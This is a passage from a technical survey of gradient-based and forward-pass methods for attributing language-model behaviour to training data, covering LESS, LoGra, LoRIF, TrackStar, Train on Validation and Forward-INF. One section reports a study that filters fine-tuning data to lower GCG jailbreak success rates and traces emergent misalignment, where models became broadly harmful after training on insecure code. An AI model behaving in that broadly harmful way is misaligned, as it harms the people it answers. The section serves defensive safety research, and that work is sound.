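The most common summary is a random projection. It multiplies a gradient with $p$ entries by a random matrix $R$ with $D$ rows and $p$ columns, leaving a list of only $D$ numbers. ($D$ now stands for the number of values kept, not for a layer's inputs.) In a simple version, each entry of $R$ is $+1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$ with equal probability. Averaged over the random choice of $R$, the dot product stays the same:

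$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R g_x) \cdot (R g_z)\big] = g_x \cdot g_z .$$

In the worked example, $g_x = (-2, -4)$ and $g_z = (-1, 0)$, with a dot product of 2. With $D = 1$, $R$ is a pair of random signs. If the signs are equal, the projected gradients are −6 and −1 (or 6 and 1), and their product is 6. If the signs differ, the product is −2. The average is 2, the true dot product, but each result is off by 4. With a larger $D$, the estimate is an average of many such results.

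For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is $\lVert g_x \rVert \lVert g_z \rVert / \sqrt{D}$, regardless of the number of parameters. The corresponding error in the cosine is about 0.011 for $D = 8{,}192$ and 0.004 for $D = 65{,}536$. Halving the error takes four times the storage.

The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As stated in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), a $D$ proportional to $\log N / \varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep all the distances among $N$ points within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct private images from gradients, calculates that 8,192 numbers keep the distances among 20,000 gradients accurate to about 10%. By the same formula, the error for a million gradients would be about 12%, so it depends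 only weakly on the size of the pool.

The 2025 paper gives the same percentage guarantee for dot products, which is too strong. The error depends on the lengths of the gradients, not on their dot product, so if the true cosine is 0.01, the noise at $D = 8{,}192$ is as large as the signal. In a pool of a million unrelated texts, the highest-scoring one would have an estimated cosine of about 0.05 by chance.

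Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that the matrix $R$ would itself take up 128 terabytes if it projected the gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers. Programs therefore generate it piece by piece from a random seed. *dattri-LLM* uses the same seed for a layer every time, because projected gradients are comparable only if the same matrix produced them. *Select or Project?* (2026) describes projecting each weight matrix's gradient separately and joining the results. Multiplying by $R$ still takes thousands of operations per parameter, and Choe and colleagues note that this usually requires more computation than the backward pass.

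Influence functions also invert the Hessian, so accurate dot products are not enough. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nothing stabilises the inverse, a projected score can be arbitrarily wrong unless $D$ is at least the number of directions in which the loss has curvature. In a large network, that is typically about the number of training examples. Most methods add a constant to the curvature, so only directions with curvature well above the constant matter. In small tests, a $D$ of 10 to 100 times the effective number of such directions was enough.

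### Cruder savings

A simpler way to shorten a gradient is to leave out most of the parameters. The most drastic version keeps only the last layer and has the blind spots that Hammoudeh and Lowd warn about. In fine-tuning, it is common to keep only LoRA's added matrices. Xia and colleagues report that this reduces the gradient for Llama 2 7B to less than 2% of its full size. Using only these matrices does not suit pretraining data, because the model learned from that data before they were added.

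Using fewer checkpoints also saves time and space. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, models trained on data chosen with four checkpoints scored 49.3 on average across three benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for one checkpoint and 46.0 for randomly chosen data.

### LESS

LESS, the method behind those figures, combines LoRA gradients with random projection. Xia and colleagues built it to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task from a pool of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. It works as follows:

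1. Train LoRA matrices for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the LoRA gradient of every example in the pool.
3. Combine each training gradient with Adam's running averages from the warm-up run to get the update that Adam would make. Leave the validation gradients as they are.
4. Project all of these to 8,192 numbers, and store the results for the pool.
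5. Average the validation gradients within each subtask of the target task. Take the cosine between this average and each stored update, multiply it by the learning rate, and add up the results over the checkpoints.
6. Give each training example its highest score on any subtask, and train the final model on the top 5%.

Write $\bar g_{j,i}$ for the average gradient of subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\Gamma_i(x)$ for the Adam update. The score is then

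$$\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(R\, \bar g_{j,i},\; R\, \Gamma_i(x)\big).$$

The warm-up provides substitute checkpoints, because the ideal ones would come from training on data that has not yet been selected. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and used the original model's gradients, the average fell to 46.2, hardly better than random selection. That version also lacked the Adam adjustment, because Adam's averages from pretraining were unavailable, so it is unclear how much the warm-up alone contributes.

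Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The stored summaries took up 17.7 GB, and selecting data for a new task took less than a minute. These were the benchmark scores of the final models:

| Model and test | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
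| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, TydiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five of them. Data chosen with Llama 2 7B's gradients worked about as well for the other two models as data chosen with their own.

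These models are now several generations old, and later evidence on LESS is mixed. LESS has become a standard baseline, including for methods that need only forward passes on the pool, but it did poorly on the very large pools mentioned earlier. There is also some doubt about one of Xia and colleagues' examples. Given a Bengali question about a passage, keyword matching picked other Bengali texts, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. Xia and colleagues took this as a sign that LESS detects similar reasoning, but Kim and colleagues' study of answer formats suggests that LESS may have picked the English question because it had the same format.

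Chang and colleagues compared their own method, TrackStar, with one similar to LESS that used optimiser rescaling and cosine similarity but only one checkpoint. Both methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that had most influenced an eight-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions. One training step on a top-ranked sentence raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.71 percentage points for the LESS-like method and 0.90 for TrackStar.

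### Projecting the two factors separately

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids both the huge random matrix and the full gradient. It starts from the factored form of a linear layer's gradient, $\sum_t a_t e_t^\top$, and projects the inputs and the output gradients with separate small matrices before multiplying them:

$$\sum_t (R_a a_t)(R_e e_t)^\top = R_a \Big( \sum_t a_t e_t^\top \Big) R_e^\top .$$

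For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting each list to 64 numbers gives a 64 × 64 table, so $D$ is 4,096. The two small projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas a single matrix that projected the whole gradient to 4,096 numbers would have 69 billion.

In some cases, the error is larger than for an ordinary projection with the same $D$. If two examples have identical inputs to a layer but unrelated output gradients, the error depends mainly on the 64 numbers kept for the output gradients, and is about 1/8 of the product of the gradients' lengths instead of 1/64. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for influence functions, that in the worst case halving the error takes sixteen times as many stored numbers instead of four times as many.

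LoGra also corrects for curvature in the compressed space, so its scores approximate influence functions. Choe and colleagues used it on Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, and at the speed they report, the first pass takes about 59 hours on one A100. After that, LoGra compared 79,000 pairs of texts per second, while EK-FAC, which recalculates the gradients, compared 12. They estimate that 256 queries would take 11,300 GPU hours with EK-FAC and less than two with LoGra.

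The LoGra paper checked accuracy on three smaller models by removing data and retraining. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than the plain dot product.

### LoRIF

LoGra's summaries are still large, and most of the time it takes to answer queries goes into loading them. Li and colleagues reduce this in LoRIF by compressing each projected table again. They approximate it as the product of two lists, $u v^\top$, or as the sum of $c$ such products. A 256 × 256 table has 65,536 numbers, while two lists of 256 have only 512. In general, the storage for each layer falls from order $D$ to order $c\sqrt{D}$. With $c = 1$, a layer's contribution to the dot product of two gradients is just

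$$(u_x \cdot u_z)(v_x \cdot v_z).$$

LoRIF simplifies the curvature correction too, by keeping only the strongest directions.

With $c = 1$, the two lists account for only 30% to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradients in GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. The rest is lost, but the method is still worthwhile because the saved space allows a much larger $D$.

To measure quality on GPT2-small, Li and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the data, used each method's scores to predict the loss of each model on a validation text, and calculated the rank correlation with the actual losses. The table shows the averages over 487 validation texts:

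| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product, projected | 617 GB | 210 seconds | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 617 GB | 241 seconds | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 617 GB | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 549 GB | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoGra, smaller $D$ | 154 GB | 56 seconds | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, $c = 1$ | 18 GB | 26 seconds | 0.207 |
| EK-FAC | 2 GB | 20 hours | 0.394 |

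LoRIF thus matched the smaller version of LoGra with about a ninth of the storage. In the leave-one-out experiment with 2,550 training runs, its average rank correlation with the measured effects was somewhat higher, at 0.397 compared with 0.365 for LoGra.

Retraining larger models so often was out of the question. For these, Li and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked examples for each query and measured how much the probability of the model's answer rose:

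| Model and method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 1.76 TB | 782 seconds | 0.55 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small | 0.09 TB | 36 seconds | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large | 0.70 TB | 470 seconds | 0.99 |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 1.95 TB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18 |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small | 0.36 TB | 223 seconds | 0.26 |
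| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large | 1.43 TB | 844 seconds | 0.39 |

The pool for Apertus-70B contained 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The figures for the two models are not comparable, because Li and colleagues set the learning rate and the number of examples in the step separately for each model.

The plain dot product came much closer to LoGra on this measure than on correlation with retraining. It raised the probability by 0.41 points for OLMo-3-7B, three-quarters of LoGra's result, while its correlation with retraining for GPT2-small was less than a fifth of LoGra's. The models differ, but one would expect this from a score that estimates the effect of a single step.

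Li and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how relevant the top-ranked example was to each query. For Apertus-70B, Claude rated 16% of LoRIF's examples and 41% of LoGra's as completely irrelevant.

### Searching a pretraining corpus

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, applies compressed gradients to pretraining data. It projects the two factors separately, as LoGra does, and keeps 65,536 numbers per text. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes for the 365 million passages used to train their eight-billion-parameter model.

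They searched this collection with 5,415 factual questions. The table shows how often one of the top ten passages stated the fact, as judged by another language model, and how much one training step on a top-ranked passage raised the probability of the right answer:

| Method | Fact in top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54 |
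| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword matching was best at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was best at finding passages that make the model more likely to give the answer. These are often different passages. For example, TrackStar's top result for a question about where someone died was about another person with the same first name.

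Chang and colleagues found that the dot product often returned long, irrelevant texts, although under the first-order approximation it should find the passages with the largest one-step effect. They sum the gradients of a text's tokens, so longer texts tend to have gradients with larger norms. (LESS averages them, which would favour short texts if it did not use the cosine.) Chang and colleagues conclude that scaling gradients to unit norm removes noise. Some of that noise may come from the projection, whose error grows with the gradient's norm, so an irrelevant gradient with a large norm can get a high score by chance.

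TrackStar's other gain comes from reducing the effect of the questions' shared wording. The questions follow 97 templates, so part of each validation gradient reflects the template instead of the fact. Chang and colleagues estimate the curvature mostly from the validation gradients, which shrinks the components those gradients have in common. In the Wikipedia search, this raised the proportion of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten results from 41% to 50%.

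### Tracing a loss of safety to training data

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model easier to talk into giving harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, published in October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues use compressed gradients to find the examples responsible. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, projects each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 table and stores that table as two lists of 32 numbers. It drops the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of layers, so the backward pass can stop early. They report a 91.5% speedup from using four blocks, which probably means nearly twice the speed rather than 91.5% less time, because the forward pass still runs through the whole network.

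They applied it to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. The validation examples were 43,469 unsafe answers from another data set, which they grouped into clusters. They scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster and removed the 20% with the highest scores. Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

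They then fine-tuned other models on what was left and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
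| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest rate for every model and did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of the other models. Since removing a random fifth changed the GCG rate by up to four points, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

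Comparing the two methods at 20% removal makes SimpleLoRIF's advantage over the judge look larger. For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it removed 10%, with a rate of 35.0%. This is still worse than SimpleLoRIF's 30.3%, but the gap is about half as large. When SimpleLoRIF removed 40%, the rate rose back to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering, possibly because the filter also removes useful safety data. At 20%, it had already removed about two-fifths of two collections meant to teach safe behaviour, including some refusals.

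Reddy and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment in two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their similarity to each model's harmful answers on other subjects. In the fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For Qwen, the figure was only 60.4%. With gradients from the models before this fine-tuning, the figures fell to 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. The method could therefore help explain such behaviour after it appears, but it probably would not have flagged the insecure code in advance.

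### How many numbers to keep

Keeping more numbers per text clearly helps in predicting the effects of retraining. On GPT2-small, LoGra's correlation rose from 0.137 to 0.214 to 0.312 as Li and colleagues quadrupled $D$ twice. Chang and colleagues found that quality began to level off at about 65,000 numbers per text for models with 154 million and one billion parameters, but not for the eight-billion-parameter model, for which limited storage kept them from going higher. They suspect that separating individual facts takes unusually many dimensions. Reddy and colleagues, who wanted to detect broad kinds of training data, found that the size of the projection made little difference.

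Compressing the gradients still requires a first pass over the pool. For OLMo-3-7B, LoGra took 67 or 68 hours to prepare the summaries at every size Li and colleagues tried, and LoRIF took 68 to 72. For Apertus-70B, the larger version of LoRIF took 20 hours longer to prepare than LoGra. It answers queries faster, but would need about 295,000 of them to make up the difference.

The only way to shorten the first pass is to do less computation on each example, for instance by truncating texts, skipping layers or using a smaller model. Choe and colleagues say that a full pass over a large model's pretraining data often costs more than a million dollars.

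## Scoring the training pool with forward passes only

Compressing the gradients saves storage and reading time, but someone still has to run a backward pass on every training example. The train-validation symmetry removes that need, since we can train on the validation set and only measure losses on the pool:

1. Run the model on every $x$ in the pool and record its loss.
2. Train the model briefly on the validation set, which gives parameters $\theta_Z$.
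3. Run the new model on the pool and record the losses again.

The score is the drop in loss,

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell(\theta, x) - \ell(\theta_Z, x).$$

Only the validation examples need backward passes. Scoring the 36,864 training examples that Jain and colleagues used takes 73,728 forward passes and one epoch of training on their 1,024 validation examples.

### Train on Validation

Jain and colleagues build on this procedure in Train on Validation, or ToV. Their main version is Interleaved ToV, which Jain and colleagues called Method A in an earlier draft. In their experiments it worked as follows:

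1. Draw a random base set of 4,096 examples from the pool and train the model on it for one epoch.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on the validation set for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the base set.
3. Run both models on the other 32,768 examples in the pool, compare their losses, and discard the copy.
4. Go back to the base model and repeat for four epochs in total. Average each example's four scores.

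The base set serves the same purpose as the warm-up run in LESS. It moves the model to a point it might reach during fine-tuning, so the scores reflect which examples would help a model that has already begun to learn from the pool.

The derivation assumes a single small step, but the validation step is a full epoch. With minibatches of 16, an epoch on 1,024 examples takes 64 steps, which at a tenth of the learning rate can move the parameters about as far as six ordinary steps.

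For language data, the method compares the two models token by token. Write $p_t(\theta, x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct token at position $t$ of the answer. The change at that token is

$$\Delta_t(x) = \log p_t(\theta_{\text{val}}, x) - \log p_t(\theta_{\text{base}}, x),$$

which is positive if training on the validation set made the token more likely. The score for an answer of $T$ tokens is

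$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} F\big(\Delta_t(x)\big).$$

Jain and colleagues try three choices of $F$: the change itself, its absolute value, and its positive part, which replaces negative changes with zero. (Their printed algorithm subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would put the least helpful examples on top. The formula for tokens has the right sign.)

Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short answers tend to be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. To counter this, Jain and colleagues sort the examples by length into ten bins of equal size and take the same number of top scorers from each.

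Half of the final selection comes from the top of the ranking, and the other half is a random sample from the base set. Jain and colleagues give two reasons for this split. Random examples keep the data diverse. Also, the scores estimate the value of adding an example to a random set, so they become less reliable when all the other examples are top scorers too. For their largest selection of 8,192 examples, the random half is the whole base set.

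### Signed and absolute changes

With $F(\Delta) = \Delta$, the score is the drop in loss used in the derivation. Using $F(\Delta) = |\Delta|$ departs from the theory, because an example whose loss rises sharply after training on the validation set gets a high score even though, to first order, training on that example would raise the validation loss.

The absolute value also changes how the tokens combine. Suppose one answer has two tokens with changes of +0.3 and −0.3, and another has two tokens with changes of +0.1 each:

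| | Changes +0.3 and −0.3 | Changes +0.1 and +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change itself | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absolute value | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Positive part | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The signed score prefers the second answer and the other two prefer the first. Averaging absolute values measures how strongly the tokens interact with the validation set, regardless of whether they help or hurt. Jain and colleagues found that all three versions beat random selection in instruction tuning. This may be because the examples that interact most strongly usually resemble the target data. Their theorems, however, cover only the signed version.

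### Tests on instructions and names

For instruction tuning, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data from three collections of instructions and answers: Slim Orca, Alpaca GPT-4 and Alpaca GPT-3.5. They drew the validation set and 10,000 test examples from the target collection, and repeated everything ten times with fresh samples. Every final model trained for 1,024 minibatches, however many examples it had to learn from. The table compares the results when they selected 8,192 examples:

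| Target | Pool | Loss compared with LESS | Better rule for ToV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slim Orca | All three | Lower | Top scorers only |
| Slim Orca | Both Alpaca sets | Slightly higher | Top scorers only |
| Slim Orca | Slim Orca | Lower | Half random |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | All three | Lower | Half random |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | Slim Orca, Alpaca GPT-3.5 | Lower | Half random |

ToV beat LESS in four of the five set-ups. The improvements over random selection were at most about 10% of the loss, but a good method could help at least as much as doubling the number of selected examples. There was a small gain even when the pool and the target were both Slim Orca, where random selection should do well.

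The comparison with LESS was not quite even, because ToV used the half-random rule while LESS used only its top scorers, as Xia and colleagues do. The last column shows that the half-random rule helped ToV in three set-ups, so some of its lead there may come from the random examples. In the first set-up the rule hurt ToV, but ToV still won. Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rate for random selection, which probably made both methods perform worse.

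All these results are test losses on data from the same collection as the validation set, so some of the gain may come from matching the form of the answers.

The other task was to decide whether each token in a text is part of a person's name. Jain and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa-base, a small multilingual model, and six combinations of four labelled data sets. ToV again beat random selection. Choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about also helped in most cases, though not as much as ToV. LESS did no better than random selection. ToV did better with the half-random rule more often here than in instruction tuning, so using only the top-scoring examples may have hurt LESS more on this task.

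### Unlearning the test example

Ko and colleagues had published a similar method, Forward-INF, in 2024. It explains a finished model's behaviour on one test example $z$. Instead of training on $z$, it takes a few steps of gradient ascent, which raise the loss on $z$, and then measures how much the loss on each training example rises:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell(\theta_{\text{ascent}}, x) - \ell(\theta, x).$$

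To first order, a gradient ascent step and a descent step give the same score. The reason for ascent is that a well-trained model has a small loss and a small gradient on a typical example, so further training on it changes very little. Each ascent step increases the loss and usually the gradient. Ko and colleagues say ascent greatly improves accuracy, but they also report that descent worked about as well in their tests.

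Their most striking result is for data leakage, where test examples have accidentally ended up in the training set. They simulated it by using training images as test images and checking whether each method ranked the image itself first:

| Method | CIFAR-10: minutes per image | CIFAR-10: ranked first | CIFAR-100: minutes per image | CIFAR-100: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 0.3 | 100% | 1.5 | 95% |
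| Influence functions, 1,000 iterations | 15 | 45% | 92 | 0% |
| TracIn, 1 checkpoint | 12 | 2% | 43 | 6% |
| TracIn, 3 checkpoints | 36 | 6% | 130 | 9% |
| TracIn, 5 checkpoints | 60 | 6% | 215 | 10% |

The paper's introduction gives TracIn's rate on CIFAR-10 as 0%, which doesn't match its table. Ko and colleagues say they drew only 20 test images and set aside a fifth of them to tune the method. A result of 2% is impossible with so few images, so they presumably tested TracIn on more. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

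It may seem odd that a dot product can miss an exact copy, since two identical gradients point in exactly the same direction. But the copy's score is $\eta \lVert g_z \rVert^2$, while another example $y$ scores

$$\eta\, \lVert g_y \rVert\, \lVert g_z \rVert \cos(g_y, g_z).$$

So $y$ outranks the copy whenever $\lVert g_y \rVert \cos(g_y, g_z)$ exceeds $\lVert g_z \rVert$. If the model has learned $z$ well, $g_z$ is short, and an almost unrelated example with a long gradient can outrank the copy. Grad-Cos would always rank the copy at the top, because its cosine is 1. The test therefore puts scores that depend on the length of the training gradient at an unusual disadvantage.

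Forward-INF approximates the same dot product, so its success needs another explanation. It probably comes from taking steps large enough for the first-order approximation to fail. Take a model like the one in the worked example, but suppose $z$ has features (1, 0) and an error of only 0.1, and an unrelated example $y$ has features (0.1, 1) and an error of 2. The dot product with $g_z$ is 0.01 for a copy of $z$ and 0.02 for $y$. With gradient ascent on $z$ at a learning rate of 0.5, the losses rise as follows:

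| Ascent steps | Rise in loss on the copy | Rise in loss on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.134 |

After one step, the ranking is the same as the dot product's. After three, the copy ranks above $y$, because each step increases the error on the copy by half but barely changes the error on $y$. Descent could never put the copy above $y$ here, because the loss on the copy starts at 0.005 and cannot fall below zero, whereas training on $z$ to the end would lower the loss on $y$ by 0.02. The leakage result is good evidence that Forward-INF can find copies, but it does not show that forward passes estimate the gradient-alignment score accurately.

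Ko and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on single pictures and looked for the picture responsible for each generated image. Forward-INF ranked the right picture first for all 20 subjects, even among 20,000 candidates. They did not run a gradient method for comparison.

In another test, they gave random labels to 400 of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored each image against itself. They report that the top 300 images included more than 80% of the mislabeled ones. Since 80% of 400 is 320, this is possible only if some of the random labels happened to be correct. Even then, nearly all of the top 300 must have been mislabeled.

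The results for text were weaker. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 on statements of fact and searched 15,000 candidates for those expressing the same fact as a query. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, was 0.21 for Forward-INF and 0.17 for TracIn. Both methods had the same limited time, and TracIn could not process enough of the candidates, so the difference partly reflects speed. With paraphrased statements, Forward-INF scored 0.20 and TracIn 0.19.

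### Steps in both directions

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) combine gradient descent and ascent. They train two copies of the same model, one to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely, then compare the two copies' losses on each training text.

There is a good mathematical reason to do this. For a small change $d$ in the parameters,

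$$\ell(\theta + d, x) - \ell(\theta - d, x) = 2\, g_x \cdot d + \text{terms of order } \lVert d \rVert^3 .$$

Averaging the sizes of the loss changes from two opposite steps cancels the curvature terms. In the original worked example, a step on $z$ at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on $x$ by 0.195, and an equal step in the opposite direction raises it by 0.205. The average is 0.2, exactly the value of the first-order formula. The cancellation is less complete in practice because Berdoz and colleagues take ten steps each way, and the gradient grows as the loss rises and shrinks as the loss falls. They also divide each entry of the gradient by an estimate of how much that parameter matters for the training data, which brings the score closer to an influence function, as in TrackStar.

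They tested the method on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia summaries and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. For each generated text, they took one gradient step on the top-ranked training texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. The table gives the average change in percent:

| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
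|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 159.1 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Both directions | 133.8 | 77.7 | 355.1 |

Using both directions also worked better than using either alone. For the top three Wikipedia texts, the change was 101% with both, 83% with ascent alone and 23% with descent alone.

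The ranking and the test both use the size of the change regardless of its sign, which favours this method over TrackStar, whose top texts are supposed to raise the probability. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so the largest averages must come mainly from increases, but the 77.7% for Wikipedia could include many decreases. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts. Removing these texts raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing those chosen by the other methods. This is stronger evidence, but it covers only four generated texts.

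A forward pass gives a loss for every token, so the losses also show which parts of a training text matter. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome that contained the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", the most affected tokens in the top-ranked training text were in the same phrase.

### Scoring whole data sets

Forward passes can also show which of several data sets affects a behaviour most. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) compares two methods. UnTrac unlearns each training data set by gradient ascent and measures the loss on the test set. UnTrac-Inv unlearns the test set once and measures the loss on every training data set. Isonuma and Titov show that the two agree to first order if each takes a single step on all its data. For UnTrac-Inv they therefore put all 256 test examples in one minibatch and took only five steps.

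One experiment looked at whether the methods confuse the form of an answer with the task. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on a mixture of four small data sets. Two contained a task similar to the test task and two an unrelated one, and one of each pair used the test's answer format. To measure the true effects, they retrained without each data set in turn. The table shows the results for one mixture, rescaled so that each row has the same average and spread:

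| | Similar task, same format | Similar task, other format | Unrelated task, same format | Unrelated task, other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.15 | 0.84 | −1.03 | −0.96 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 1.06 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −1.25 |
| Grad-Cos | 1.20 | 0.71 | −1.31 | −0.60 |
| Grad-Dot | −0.56 | 1.73 | −0.66 | −0.51 |

UnTrac-Inv and Grad-Cos separated the similar tasks from the unrelated ones, but Grad-Dot did not. All three did so in a second mixture, where UnTrac-Inv came closest to the retraining results. Isonuma and Titov also traced toxic, biased and false answers to the eight pretraining data sets of a 125-million-parameter model, and report that their methods were much more accurate than the gradient-based ones. They chose their settings using the toxicity test, so the tests for biased and false answers are better evidence.

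Averaging over a whole data set removes much of the noise in individual scores, which makes this an easier problem than ranking single examples.

### How large the step should be

The validation step has to be large enough to produce a measurable change in loss and small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. Suppose the step has learning rate $s$, and rounding puts an error of up to $\delta$ on each recorded loss. Dividing the drop in loss by $s$ estimates the dot product $\bar g \cdot g_x$, with an error of up to about

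$$\frac{s}{2}\, C + \frac{2\delta}{s}, \qquad C = \big|\, \bar g^\top H_x\, \bar g \,\big| .$$

The curvature error grows with $s$ and the rounding error shrinks. Their sum is smallest at $s = 2\sqrt{\delta / C}$. The table shows both effects for the original worked example, where the dot product is 2 and $C$ is 1, if we round the losses to three decimal places:

| Learning rate on $z$ | Recorded drop in loss on $x$ | Estimated dot product |
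|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Large models often calculate in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. If a program stores the losses in this format, smaller changes can vanish. It helps to calculate the losses in 32-bit numbers and to update a 32-bit copy of the weights, but rounding inside the network still adds noise. Random elements such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network during training, must be off for both forward passes.

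At the other extreme, the model starts to overfit the validation set, the change in loss depends increasingly on the curvature of each training example's loss, and the symmetry fails. Isonuma and Titov found UnTrac-Inv fairly sensitive to both the learning rate and the number of steps, while UnTrac worked well over a wider range.

Ko and colleagues suggest tuning the step by using some training examples as test examples and adjusting the number of steps until each one is the top-ranked training example for itself. This is practical, but it favours larger steps than the theory allows, as the leakage example shows. To estimate the dot product, one could instead calculate exact gradients for a few hundred training examples and choose the step size whose scores best match the resulting dot products.

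### How much computation it saves

If a forward pass on one example takes 1 unit of computation and a gradient takes 3, scoring $N$ training examples against one validation set takes $2N$ units with forward passes and $3N$ with gradients, plus a small amount of computation for the validation set. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Interleaved ToV scores the pool at four points in training, so it needs eight forward passes on each example.

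The saving disappears when there are several separate validation sets, for example when someone wants to explain many different answers. The original losses need measuring only once, but every validation set requires its own updated model and another pass over the pool. For $Q$ validation sets, the cost is $(1 + Q)N$. With gradients it stays near $3N$, because each training gradient can serve all the validation sets:

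| Separate validation sets | Forward passes only | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2N$ | $3N$ |
| 2 | $3N$ | $3N$ |
| 10 | $11N$ | $3N$ |
| 1,000 | $1{,}001N$ | $3N$ to $4N$ |

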